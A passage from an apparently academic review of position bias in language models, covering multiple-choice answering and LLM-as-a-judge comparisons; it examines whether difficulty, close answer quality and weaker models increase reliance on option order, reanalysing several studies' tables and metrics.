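Low confidence and flips are closely related almost by definition, because a small position offset is enough to reverse two options with nearly equal scores. The result is good evidence that position changes the outcome of close decisions, but weaker evidence that a model adopts a new strategy when a question becomes hard.

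Order sensitivity is also a limited gauge of difficulty because a lower flip rate doesn't show that a model finds the questions easier. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared several ways of having models answer MMLU and science questions, and found that accuracy, flip rate and the imbalance between positions did not consistently change together. Order sensitivity sometimes fell without any gain in accuracy.

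### More options or harder content?

Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, varied difficulty in two ways. They used the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, and they made a simpler version of each four-option question by removing one wrong option at random. They ran each question with the correct answer in every position.

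Their ten models came from three families: BLOOM, FLOR (a version of BLOOM with further training) and Mistral. To measure first-option preference, they left out the cases in which a model chose the last option and tested whether the remaining choices were evenly spread. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of those choices that went to position *i*, and *k* is the number of positions counted, the size of the effect is

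φ = √( *k* × Σ(*p*<sub>i</sub> − 1/*k*)² )

An even spread gives zero. The researchers call 0.1 a small effect and 0.5 or more a large one. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, four options, easy → challenge | φ, three options, easy → challenge | φ, four options, easy → challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOR 1.3B | 28% → 25% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 1.03 → 1.04 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 32% → 26% | 0.75 → 0.78 | 1.04 → 1.09 |
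| BLOOM 7.1B, instruction-tuned | 80% → 61% | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% → 65% | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 88% → 75% | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.08 |

Mina and colleagues conclude that having fewer options weakens the preference for the first one, and that harder content does not necessarily strengthen it. Their figures give reasons to doubt both conclusions.

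The first conclusion is doubtful because the scale of φ depends on how many positions are counted. With *k* positions, the largest possible φ is √(*k* − 1), which a model reaches by always picking the first option. Leaving out the last option leaves three positions in the four-option version and two in the three-option version, so the maximum drops from 1.41 to 1. Suppose a model automatically picks the first option in a share *s* of the counted cases and spreads the rest evenly. Its φ is 1.41*s* with three positions and *s* with two, although its behaviour is the same. In the six models with large effects, the four-option φ was on average 1.40 times the three-option φ, almost exactly the ratio that the change of scale alone would produce.

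If the researchers instead counted all three positions in the simpler version, the scales match, but only that version's results include choices of the last option. So there is little evidence that removing an option weakens the bias.

Other studies give mixed evidence on the effect of extra options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also reports that order sensitivity grows with the number of options. In Khan and L's data, however, Laya changed its answer on 33.0% of the questions in a five-option category and on 26.7% in the twelve-option categories, so the subject of the questions may matter more than the number of options.

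The six models with large effects scored between 28% and 35% on the easy four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The easy set was already too hard for them, so moving to the challenge set changed little, and their φ stayed about the same. The other four models could answer most of the easy questions, and their accuracy fell by 13 to 20 points on the challenge set. All four had a slightly higher φ on the challenge set, by 0.01 to 0.10, with both three and four options. Read this way, the study supports the idea that position matters more as content gets harder, as long as the model can answer the easier questions.

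It also fits the common account in that the models that scored near chance had a very strong preference for the first option, and no model showed a preference for the last.

Mina and colleagues also tested models' tendency to repeat whichever label is most common among the worked examples in the prompt. They made a film-review task harder by adding a "neutral" label to "positive" and "negative". The bias grew in six of the ten models and shrank slightly in the other four, the same four that could do the easy science questions.

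### Damaging the model instead of changing the question

Harder questions usually differ from easy ones in subject, wording or length. Khan, L and Misri (2026) avoided these differences in *Bits or permutations?* by using the same 1,200 four-option questions throughout and making the model worse. They rounded the numbers stored inside Qwen3-0.6B more and more coarsely, which destroys information. As a control, they added random noise of the same size as the error from rounding to 4 bits, in two separate draws.

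The flip rate in the table is the share of pairs of orderings for which the model chose different options. The last column is the share of choices that would have to change position to make the split across positions even.

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | Flip rate | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 41.6% | 0.15 |
| Random noise, first draw | 38.6% | 57.7% | 0.15 |
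| Rounded to 4 bits | 35.1% | 64.1% | 0.53 |
| Random noise, second draw | 33.4% | 65.8% | 0.37 |
| Rounded to 3 bits | 25.4% | 75.0% | 0.62 |

The flip rate rises each time accuracy falls, but the preference for particular positions does not always rise with it. With the first draw of noise, the model lost almost 11 points of accuracy and flipped far more often, but its choices were spread over the four positions at least as evenly as before. A second draw of the same strength more than doubled the imbalance.

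In this design, a model that guessed randomly among the four options would have a flip rate of about 75%, and so would a model that always answered A. The flip rate alone therefore can't distinguish random guessing from always choosing A. The experiment covers two small models from one family. The letters also stayed in the same order, so label bias could explain the imbalance too.

The evidence is strongest that changing the order changes more of a model's answers when the model understands the content less well. The evidence that those answers go to the first option is much weaker. They did in Llama on the Italian questions and in the weakest models on the science questions, but Gemini 2 moved the other way, and all five models preferred the second reply in a debate. The increase in changed answers also doesn't show that difficulty creates the bias, because a constant preference for one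 position will decide more answers as the model's preference based on content weakens.

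## Does the bias grow when the two answers are close in quality?

Even a capable judge can find a comparison hard because the two answers differ too little in quality. The content signal *d* is then small, so a constant position offset *b* should produce more flips as the quality gap narrows. This reasoning predicts how often position decides the verdict, but not which position wins.

### A gap measured with the judges' own verdicts

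In the largest test, by Shi and colleagues, 15 judges made over 150,000 judgements on 22 tasks. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from one fixed baseline model. On DevBench, the software-design benchmark, they compared ten models with a human baseline. Position consistency was lowest when a model and the baseline won about equally often, and it rose as either side won more often.

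The researchers also used regression to predict position consistency and preference fairness from the quality gap, the judge, the task, the model being judged and the length of the texts. The table shows how much the unexplained variation grows when the regression omits one factor, calculated from the paper's residual sums of squares. A dash means the final regression did not include the factor.

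| Omitted factor | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 25% | 24% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Judge | 25% | 153% | 46% | 135% |
| Length of the answers | 0.1% | 0.5% | – | 0.1% |

The quality gap helps to predict whether a judge changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, and length hardly matters. The gap does little to predict which position the judge favours, which depends mostly on the judge. However, the fairness columns may understate the gap's effect, because a regression on a signed score can miss a bias that shrinks towards zero from both sides. In Shi and colleagues' plots, the Claude and Gemini Pro judges became fairer as the gap widened, while the GPT judges' scores stayed close to zero throughout.

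The result for consistency has a more serious problem. The quality gap doesn't come from human ratings. Shi and colleagues calculate it from the judges' own verdicts, and they count every flip as a tie. Let *W* be the share of swap tests that a model wins in both orders, and *X* the share that it loses in both orders. All other tests count as half a win, so

- overall win rate = *W* + ½(1 − *W* − *X*)
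- quality gap = |overall win rate − ½| = ½|*W* − *X*|

Position consistency is at least *W* + *X*, which can't be smaller than |*W* − *X*|. It follows that

quality gap ≤ ½ × position consistency

If a judge is consistent in 40% of swap tests, the measured quality gap can't exceed 0.2, however much the two answers differ. A measured gap of 0.4 means that consistency is at least 80%. Part of the reported relationship between the gap and consistency therefore follows from how the gap is defined.

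Across many judges, consistency would rise with the measured quality gap even if the answers were always equally good. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of equally good answers. If it always picks the first option, its consistency is 0 and its measured gap is 0. If it instead has a firm but arbitrary favourite in every pair, its consistency is 1 and its measured gap averages about 0.12, because ten arbitrary preferences usually don't split five to five.

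The finding may still be right. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found fewer conflicting verdicts when the two answers' scores were further apart. But the size of the effect in the table is not a reliable estimate of how much closeness matters. A reliable estimate requires a measure of quality that the judge's flips can't influence.

### Closeness measured in other ways

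People's verdicts are one measure of how close two answers are in quality. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and annotators could call a tie on each of five criteria. They called a tie on relevance in 42.7% of pairs and on naturalness in 38.4%, so the answers were about equally hard to separate on both. Yet the twelve model judges showed much stronger position bias on relevance. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the second answer) to +1 (always choosing the first), they averaged +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness.

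This comparison is rough because the judges could also call ties, which count as zero on that scale. A direct test would compare the flip rate on pairs that people called ties with the flip rate on the other pairs.

Two answers that people consider close in quality may not be close for a judge model. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five most accurate judges all gave the same verdict and the annotators disagreed with it. In 57% of these cases, the judges preferred one answer where the annotators saw a tie. Those five judges had almost no overall position bias, so a more likely cause is a shared preference for something in the content, such as length. For the tied pairs, the judges' *d* was large although the annotators saw no difference.

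Zarei and colleagues measured closeness by how similar the texts were. They cut all the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, because judges had tended to prefer the longer one. They then compared pairs that produced flips with pairs that produced consistent verdicts. The average similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.876 for pairs with flips and 0.868 for pairs with consistent verdicts. A second measure, based on who does what to whom in each sentence, also differed little between the groups.

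Zarei and colleagues suggest that models fall back on position throughout their data because nearly all of the summaries are close paraphrases of each other. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, since the data contain few clearly different pairs for comparison. Similarity is also a poor measure of the quality gap, because one wrong date can make a summary much worse while leaving it almost identical to the other.

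### Nearly identical stories

The benchmark developer Lech Mazur (2026) used only close pairs. In each swap test, a judge picks the better of two lightly edited versions of the same story. The benchmark has 193 pairs, or 386 prompts per judge. *Ingest* (2026), a third party's notes on the first release, lists 10,422 answers, which matches 27 judges each answering every prompt.

In that release, from April 2026, the median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it gave a clear verdict both times, and the average first-pick rate was 63%. By June, Mazur had tested 36 models, with a median flip rate of 41.3% and an average first-pick rate of 64.3%.

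Erratic judging could account for part of the median flip rate, but it would leave the first-pick rate near 50%. The average first-pick rate was 64.3%, which, by the formula for that rate, means that flips towards the first story outnumbered flips towards the last by about 29 in every 100 pairs.

The same formula shows how differently individual models behaved:

- GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, picked the first story 82.3% of the time. Flips towards the first story must therefore exceed flips towards the last by about 65% of pairs. Its flip rate in April was 66%, the highest of any model, so nearly all of its flips went to the first story.
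- Mistral Large 3 had a first-pick rate of only 27.4%. Flips towards the last story must exceed flips towards the first by about 45% of pairs.
- Claude Fable 5 flipped on 27.3% of pairs. Whatever the direction of those flips, its first-pick rate must lie between about 36% and 64%.

GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 leaned in opposite directions on the same stories, so the closeness of the pairs can't explain that difference. The benchmark shows that position can decide a large share of close comparisons, even for a recent model such as GPT-5.4. It can't show that bias grows as answers become closer, because it has no pairs with a wide gap in quality.

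*Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a study by the company Crow Tech, took quality out of the comparison. According to its summary, 42 models chose between two words in 30 pairs where neither word was meant to be correct. The models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% when the words were swapped. The average, about 68%, reflects position, and half the difference, about 8 points, reflects a preference for particular words.

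When the prompt also contained a sentence of context, the average fell to about 53%. So even a weak reason to prefer one word may have been enough to override the position bias. But adding the sentence also changed the prompt's layout, and opposite preferences among the 42 models could cancel out in the average.

### When the direction reverses

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that when two options are close in quality, whether models favour the first one depends on how good both options are. They asked models to choose between two CVs for a job, or between two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared options within a tier, so a model might choose between two excellent CVs or two weak ones.

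The researchers picked pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1, with each order used equally often.

| Task and model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
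| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| CVs, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| CVs, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| CVs, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model preferred the first option in the best tier and the second option in the worst. The tier at which the preference reversed varied by model. Label bias can't explain the colour results, because the prompt named two colours in a sentence, without labels, and the model replied with one of them.

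The researchers chose pairs whose outcome depended on order, so the table doesn't show how common position bias is in hiring or decorating. Each colour tier also used only one pair per model, and the worst tier for GPT-4o-mini compared two near-blacks, Onyx and Obsidian. The CVs give broader support because they covered four professions.

Difficulty alone can't produce this reversal. A smaller *d* means that *b* determines the choice in more cases, but it can't turn a positive *b* into a negative one. So the position offset *b* must depend on the options, and in these experiments it fell as their quality fell.

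Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares the options with an implicit standard learned in training. One way to write this down is to suppose that the model exaggerates how far the first option lies from the standard. If both options have quality *q*, the standard is *r*, and the exaggeration is a factor of 1 + *k*, then

lead of the first option = (1 + *k*)(*q* − *r*) − (*q* − *r*) = *k*(*q* − *r*)

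The lead is positive when both options are above the standard and negative when both are below it. A simpler rule of taking the first option if it is good enough, and otherwise taking the next one, would give the same pattern. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Yin and colleagues' explanation fits choices among three options less well. Models again moved from the first option towards later ones as quality fell, but not always to the last. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one of three plain whites 83% of the time. If the model exaggerated only the first option's faults, it should have picked the second and third equally often. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation doesn't obviously extend to the middle option.

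The layout of the prompt can also reverse the direction of the bias. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders in 52.3% of swap tests, and whichever came last in 1.0%. When they put the article after the summaries, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. The summaries were the same in both layouts, so the quality gap was too. Across four judges and two layouts, the judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight cases, although in one of those the margin was only a percentage point.

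### Error or harmless tie-break?

If two answers are equally good, a judge that must choose has to use something other than quality, and always taking the first is as defensible as tossing a coin. A judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped has made an error only if one answer is better, because it has then picked the worse one in one of the two orders.

Greedy decoding hides a model's preference between two options when the position bias is larger than the preference. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model values option X at 5.0 and option Y at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 when it is X and by 5.3 to 5.0 when it is Y, so the model looks indifferent although it slightly prefers Y. If random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 affects the comparison, X wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and Y wins 87.5%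 of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, Y wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the preference.

Sampling at temperature 1 adds such noise. With greedy decoding, the three original models had picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour pair, across all four tiers. The researchers then ran each pair 600 times at temperature 1, half in each order. They found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of the twelve CV pairs. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy in 65% of runs. Yin and colleagues call such preferences "fragile" because the order can override them.

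This shows that position does more than break exact ties. But the preferences are the model's own, and there is no independent evidence that hot pink is the better colour for a child's room. Many were also slight, such as 56% to 44%. With 600 runs, a split must reach roughly 54% to 46% to be distinguishable from chance. More runs would reveal smaller preferences, so whether a pair counts as a tie or a fragile preference depends partly on the number of runs.

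Position can override content only when the quality difference *d* is smaller than the position offset *b*, so the answer chosen by mistake is worse by less than *b* on the model's own scale of quality. That difference is negligible when *b* is small, but a large *b* lets position decide between answers that differ in ways that matter.

Zarei and colleagues' results for separate criteria suggest that some real differences fall within that range. In one condition, GPT-5-mini wrote an analysis of each summary first and could declare a tie. It picked the same position both times in 20.3% of swap tests on informativeness, against 0.2% on coherence and none on fluency. The judges often called the summaries equal on coherence and fluency, whereas informativeness required them to decide which facts mattered more. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ties.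 A tie between equivalent answers is a sign that presentation did not sway the judge, but a tie between answers with a moderate quality gap means the judge missed a difference.

Breaking a tie by position can be harmless once but do damage when repeated. Suppose that two story-writing models are equally good, and a developer always lists the first model's stories first. A judge with Mazur's median flip rate of 41.3%, whose flips all favour the first story and whose other verdicts split evenly, would give the first model 71% of the wins, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was clearly better. If the developer used the verdicts as training data, the next model would learn to imitate stories that had won because they were listed first.

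In hiring, the tie-break decides who gets the job, and a fixed order such as the alphabet would favour the same people every time. Position bias can also hide other biases. When Yin and colleagues paired men with women in the second-best tier of CVs, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6.2% when it was a man, so women won 67% of the comparisons overall. In the worst tier, it always chose the second candidate, so men and women each won exactly half and the totals alone would have suggested equal treatment.

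## Do weaker models rely on position more?

A "weaker" model can be one with less general capability, meaning it does worse across many kinds of task, or one with less competence, meaning it gets a particular task right less often. Researchers often use a model's size as a rough stand-in for general capability, but a larger model can be less competent at a particular task. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, an open family of models that process images and video, beat the 38-billion-parameter version on one video benchmark, 79.2% to 72.4%, but lost on another, 51.1% to 62.0%.

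The fallback account predicts that a model will pick the first option on tasks it can't do, however capable it is on other tasks.

### Choosing among answers about a video

The InternVL3 figures come from *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which is also the closest test of the account. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each multiple-choice question about a long video eight times. A second model, the verifier, received the eight answers and frames from the video, then picked an option. The researchers also ran each verifier without the eight answers, and used its accuracy there, the standalone accuracy, to measure its competence on the benchmark.

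To measure position bias, they used

A-lift = share of questions on which the verifier picks A − share on which A is correct

A verifier that is always right has an A-lift of zero. On a test where A is correct 20% of the time, a verifier that always answers A has an A-lift of 80 points.

Across ten configurations, verifiers with lower standalone accuracy tended to have higher A-lift (rank correlation −0.954). But this trend depends on one weak verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, and was absent among the more capable verifiers. In a test that compared verifiers within each benchmark, the probability of getting such a trend by chance was 1.3% with Phi-3.5-Vision and 34% without it.

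The clearest case is EgoSchema, a set of 500 questions with five options each. The correct answer was A in 20.2% of them and E in 23.4%, so favoring A lowers accuracy. Phi-3.5-Vision's A-lift was +4.4 points with 16 frames and +8.0 with 48. No other verifier's A-lift exceeded +1.4.

Part of any link between accuracy and A-lift is arithmetic. Every surplus A is a wrong answer, so A-lift can't exceed the verifier's error rate, and a verifier that is right 90% of the time can't have an A-lift above 10 points. This limit doesn't explain the EgoSchema result, because InternVL3-38B picked the wrong option on about 22% of the questions, which would allow an A-lift of about 22 points, and its A-lift was 1.4.

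A model that answers some questions with high accuracy can still have a position bias on others. In a study cited by Khan and colleagues, Hiroki Tamba tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

### A threshold or one unusual model?

The paper interprets its results as a threshold effect, in which verifiers drift towards early options only below some level of competence. The data fit this reading, but only one model, Phi-3.5-Vision, shows the drift clearly, and it may differ from the others in some other way, such as its training. Establishing a threshold would require testing several weak models from different families.

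Phi-3.5-Vision's A-lift doesn't closely follow its accuracy across benchmarks either. Its standalone accuracy was lower on Video-Holmes (32.5%) than on MLVU-Test (38.6%), but its A-lift was also smaller, at +4.2 points against +8.6. On a third benchmark, TempCompass, its A-lift was zero.

Qwen3.5-27B at first appeared to be a second biased model because of a technical fault. An initial limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some of its replies, and its A-lift as a verifier was +5.8 points on MLVU-Test and +2.2 on Video-Holmes. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a corrected method for extracting answers, the figures became −2.2 and −2.8.

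On Video-Holmes, which has six options, Phi-3.5-Vision's position bias changed gradually from one option to the next. If the model had simply defaulted to the first option, it would have picked A too often and every other option too rarely. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the model picked each option minus how often that option was correct.

| First (A) | B | C | D | E | Last (F) |
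|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.25 | +3.81 | +2.34 | +1.52 | −4.41 | −7.51 |

Phi-3.5-Vision avoided the last option more than it favoured the first. Capable verifiers also avoided the last option, though usually less strongly. In 21 of 22 combinations of verifier and benchmark, the verifier picked the last option less often than that option was correct. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did so on Video-Holmes, by 1.6 points. The proposed threshold therefore applies to the surplus of early choices, not to position bias in general. The options also kept their alphabetical labels throughout, so the slope could reflect a preference for early letters.

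### The bias appears in bare-letter replies

The prompt asked for a reply of the form "Answer: X". Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes used this form and sometimes gave only the letter. Almost all of its surplus of A's came from the letter-only replies. The table shows four of the eight settings in which it gave both kinds of reply.

| Benchmark and frames | Accuracy, full form | Accuracy, bare letter | A-lift, bare letter |
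|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema, 16 frames | 69.7% | 69.8% | +6.7 |
| EgoSchema, 48 frames | 67.7% | 63.4% | +13.8 |
| Video-Holmes, 48 frames | 53.4% | 41.7% | +24.0 |
| MLVU-Test, 48 frames | 70.2% | 56.8% | +29.1 |

The A-lift was statistically significant in all eight settings for bare-letter replies and in none for full-form replies. On EgoSchema with 48 frames, bare-letter replies accounted for about 37 of the 40 surplus A's. A researcher who discarded bare-letter replies as badly formatted would have missed the bias.

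The questions don't explain the difference. Option A was correct about equally often for both kinds of reply. On the MLVU-Test questions that Phi-3.5-Vision answered with a bare letter, InternVL3-38B had an A-lift of about one point or less. Phi-3.5-Vision answered some questions with a bare letter at one number of frames and in the full form at another. On those questions, it picked the first option more often when it gave a bare letter, by 25 points on MLVU-Test and 18 on Video-Holmes.

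This is good evidence that the bias is correlated with the form of the reply, but it doesn't show that replying with a bare letter causes the bias, because the model chose the form itself. Low confidence, for example, could make the model both drop the word "Answer" and choose A. Requiring the model to answer the same questions in each form would test whether the form causes the bias.

The result only partly supports the fallback account. Bare-letter replies were less accurate in seven of the eight settings, as we would expect if the model gave them when it had little evidence to use. But on EgoSchema with 16 frames, only the bare-letter replies favoured A even though both kinds of reply were equally accurate, so lower competence can't explain the difference.

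### Larger models on an exam

Li and colleagues compared models by size, so their study is a test of general capability. The table gives the accuracy spread on MMLU, in percentage points, for all eight of their models when answering directly, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
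| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model has the largest spread in both columns, but spread declines unevenly as size increases. Without examples, Qwen3-235B's spread is nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. The rank correlation between size and spread is −0.36 for the seven models of known size but 0.03 without Qwen3-1.7B, so a single weak model again accounts for the trend.

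Total size is also a crude measure, because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and Qwen3-235B only about 22 billion. Ordering the Qwen3 models by the number of parameters they use per token doesn't produce a steady decline either.

With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. The examples caused part of this drop. They also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's spread in accuracy across answer positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points, but hardly changed Qwen3-8B's. Prompting the models to reason before answering reduced most of the spreads.

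The models were generally most accurate when the correct answer came first, which fits a preference for the first option. But the spread in accuracy across positions doesn't show whether a model chose by position on the questions it couldn't answer.

Other comparisons by model size find a similar tendency, with large exceptions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice tests once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Scores tended to vary more for smaller models, although the order affected frontier models too. Some of that variation comes from random sampling, so *Medmarks* also repeated one small test without reordering. For Grok 4, reordering had a larger effect than random sampling.

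*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* found that larger models were only slightly less sensitive to the order of options. The study measured how far each model's accuracy fell from its average under the worst order. On two benchmarks, the drop was about 3 points smaller for a model with 27 billion parameters than for one with 2.2 billion.

### Less accurate judges are less consistent

A competent judge picks the better of two answers, and several studies measure this ability directly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test suite called SAGE that checks whether a judge's verdict reverses when the two answers swap places. In a preliminary test with 1,120 pairs, the verdict did not reverse in 76.2% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-4B is half the size of Llama 3 8B,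 so size alone doesn't explain the order.

These inconsistency rates aren't quite flip rates, because SAGE allows ties. A judge that calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other also counts as inconsistent. The 50% limit that Awuni and colleagues calculated for random inconsistency assumes a forced choice, so it doesn't apply here. With three possible verdicts, a judge that ignores position disagrees with itself most often when each verdict has a probability of one third:

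highest rate from chance alone = 1 − 3 × (⅓)² = ⅔

Llama 3 8B's rate of 76.2% is above this limit, so position must have affected its verdicts. Erratic judging alone could in principle explain the other two rates. None of the three rates shows which position the judge favours.

Feng and colleagues then tested 13 judges on two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and one capable model wrote the hard set, so the answers in that set were closer in quality. The table shows the inconsistency rates of five judges.

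| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

GPT-5 Chat was less consistent than the much smaller Qwen3-4B on both sets, which general capability doesn't easily explain. Skill at judging is a better predictor of consistency. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency on the easy set had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar, a separate benchmark in which some of the worse answers are deliberately attractive. The two measures come from different questions, so they are not correlated just because flipped verdicts lower accuracy.

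Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on LLMBar. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax models. The arithmetic link between accuracy and flip rate contributes to this correlation. The researchers describe the result as an association and don't claim a mechanism.

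Qwen3-1.7B's results are also evidence against the fallback account. Its accuracy was 46.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If that was also its average over both orders, the 32% of pairs in which its verdict flipped contributed 16 points, because half of the verdicts in those pairs are right. The other 30.3 points must come from pairs in which it preferred the better answer both times, which leaves 37.7% in which it preferred the worse answer both times. So although the model couldn't do the task, it chose the worse answer consistently more often than it chose by position.

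### Is general capability or competence the better predictor?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with their built-in reasoning turned off. On MT-Bench, the rate at which a judge picked the first answer differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and as much as 19.2 (Qwen3-8B). GPT-5.4-mini agreed with human verdicts least often, yet its rate was only 1.3 points from 50%, while the larger GPT-5.4's was 8.3 points away.

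In the published figures, judges' position bias on MT-Bench has a rank correlation of about −0.30 with their agreement with human verdicts on that benchmark, and about −0.64 with their accuracy on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Ability elsewhere may predict the bias better than competence on the task at hand, or JudgeBench may simply be the better test of judging ability. The second explanation is plausible because agreement on MT-Bench ranged only from 79% to 85%, so small differences determine the ranking, and human verdicts there are partly a matter of taste.

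The flip rates give clearer evidence that a judge's competence affects how much it relies on position. Norman and colleagues expected judges to flip more often on JudgeBench because it is harder than MT-Bench, and the median flip rate did rise from about 9% to 17%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%, and both judges got only about two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs right. JudgeBench had clearer answers than MT-Bench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got about 96% of its pairs right and flipped roughly 40% less often than on MT-Bench.

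Specialised models provide a sharper contrast because they can be very good at a subject but poor at a related task. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two mathematical proofs was correct. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and some of the models specialise in writing Lean proofs.

| Model | Accuracy, correct proof first | Accuracy, correct proof second | Same choice in both orders |
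|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 14.1% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 37.2% | 34.4% | 77.2% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B behaved as the fallback account predicts. It can write proofs but could barely judge them, and it nearly always picked the first one. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn only from correct proofs, so they never learn to spot errors.

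The other two models that did badly showed little overall preference for either position. GPT-4o's average accuracy was also close to 50%, and its choice changed with the order in more than half of the pairs, but it leaned only slightly towards the second proof. Many of these changes may be random, since the researchers sampled its replies at temperature 1. Gödel-Prover-V2-32B was even less accurate, but the order made little difference. Its accuracy was well below 50% in both orders, so it either preferred incorrect proofs or gave replies that the scoring counted as wrong.

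Among the models that were poor at judging proofs, one strongly preferred the first option, another chose almost at random and a third failed consistently. Even the best judge of proofs in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, was 15 points less accurate when the correct proof came second. Capable models can also rely heavily on position when the answers are similar in quality, as GPT-5.4 did with nearly identical stories.

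### Which position do the weakest models favour?

Some small models favour the first option strongly. In the multilingual judging study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the twelve judges had an average position score of +0.14, where +1 means always choosing the first answer. Two small models had the highest scores, Qwen2.5-7B at +0.48 and Llama 3.1 8B at +0.30.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 options, with the correct answers spread evenly over the list. As the lists grew, the models chose more often from the front, and this shift was strongest in smaller models. The front of a 160-option list includes many positions, so this preference resembles Phi-3.5-Vision's gradual slope more than a simple fallback to the first option.

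Not every small model favours the first option. In the proof-judging test by Ulusan and colleagues, RISE-Judge-7B, a small model trained to compare answers, was right 33.2% of the time when the correct proof came first and 58.4% when it came second. It was a poor judge of proofs, as the fallback account requires, but it favoured the second proof.

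## Does difficulty create the bias or reveal it?

A model's answers depend more on position when the content gives it less to go on, and there are two possible explanations. On the fallback account, a model judges by content when it can and uses position only when it can't, so difficulty creates the bias. On the masking account, a model has the same preference for a position on every question, but strong evidence outweighs it on easy ones, so difficulty only reveals the bias.

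Labruna and colleagues take the fallback view, calling position bias "conditional—not fixed" and describing it as a strategy that emerges when better cues are missing. If they are right, a correction measured on easy questions would be too small for hard ones, whereas under the masking account a developer could measure a model's position bias once and subtract it on every question.

### A constant preference can look like a growing one

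A model that samples its answers turns the first option's lead, which combines the position offset *b* and the content signal *d*, into a probability. With two options, the conversion is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which gives 50% for a lead of zero and approaches 100% as the lead grows. So

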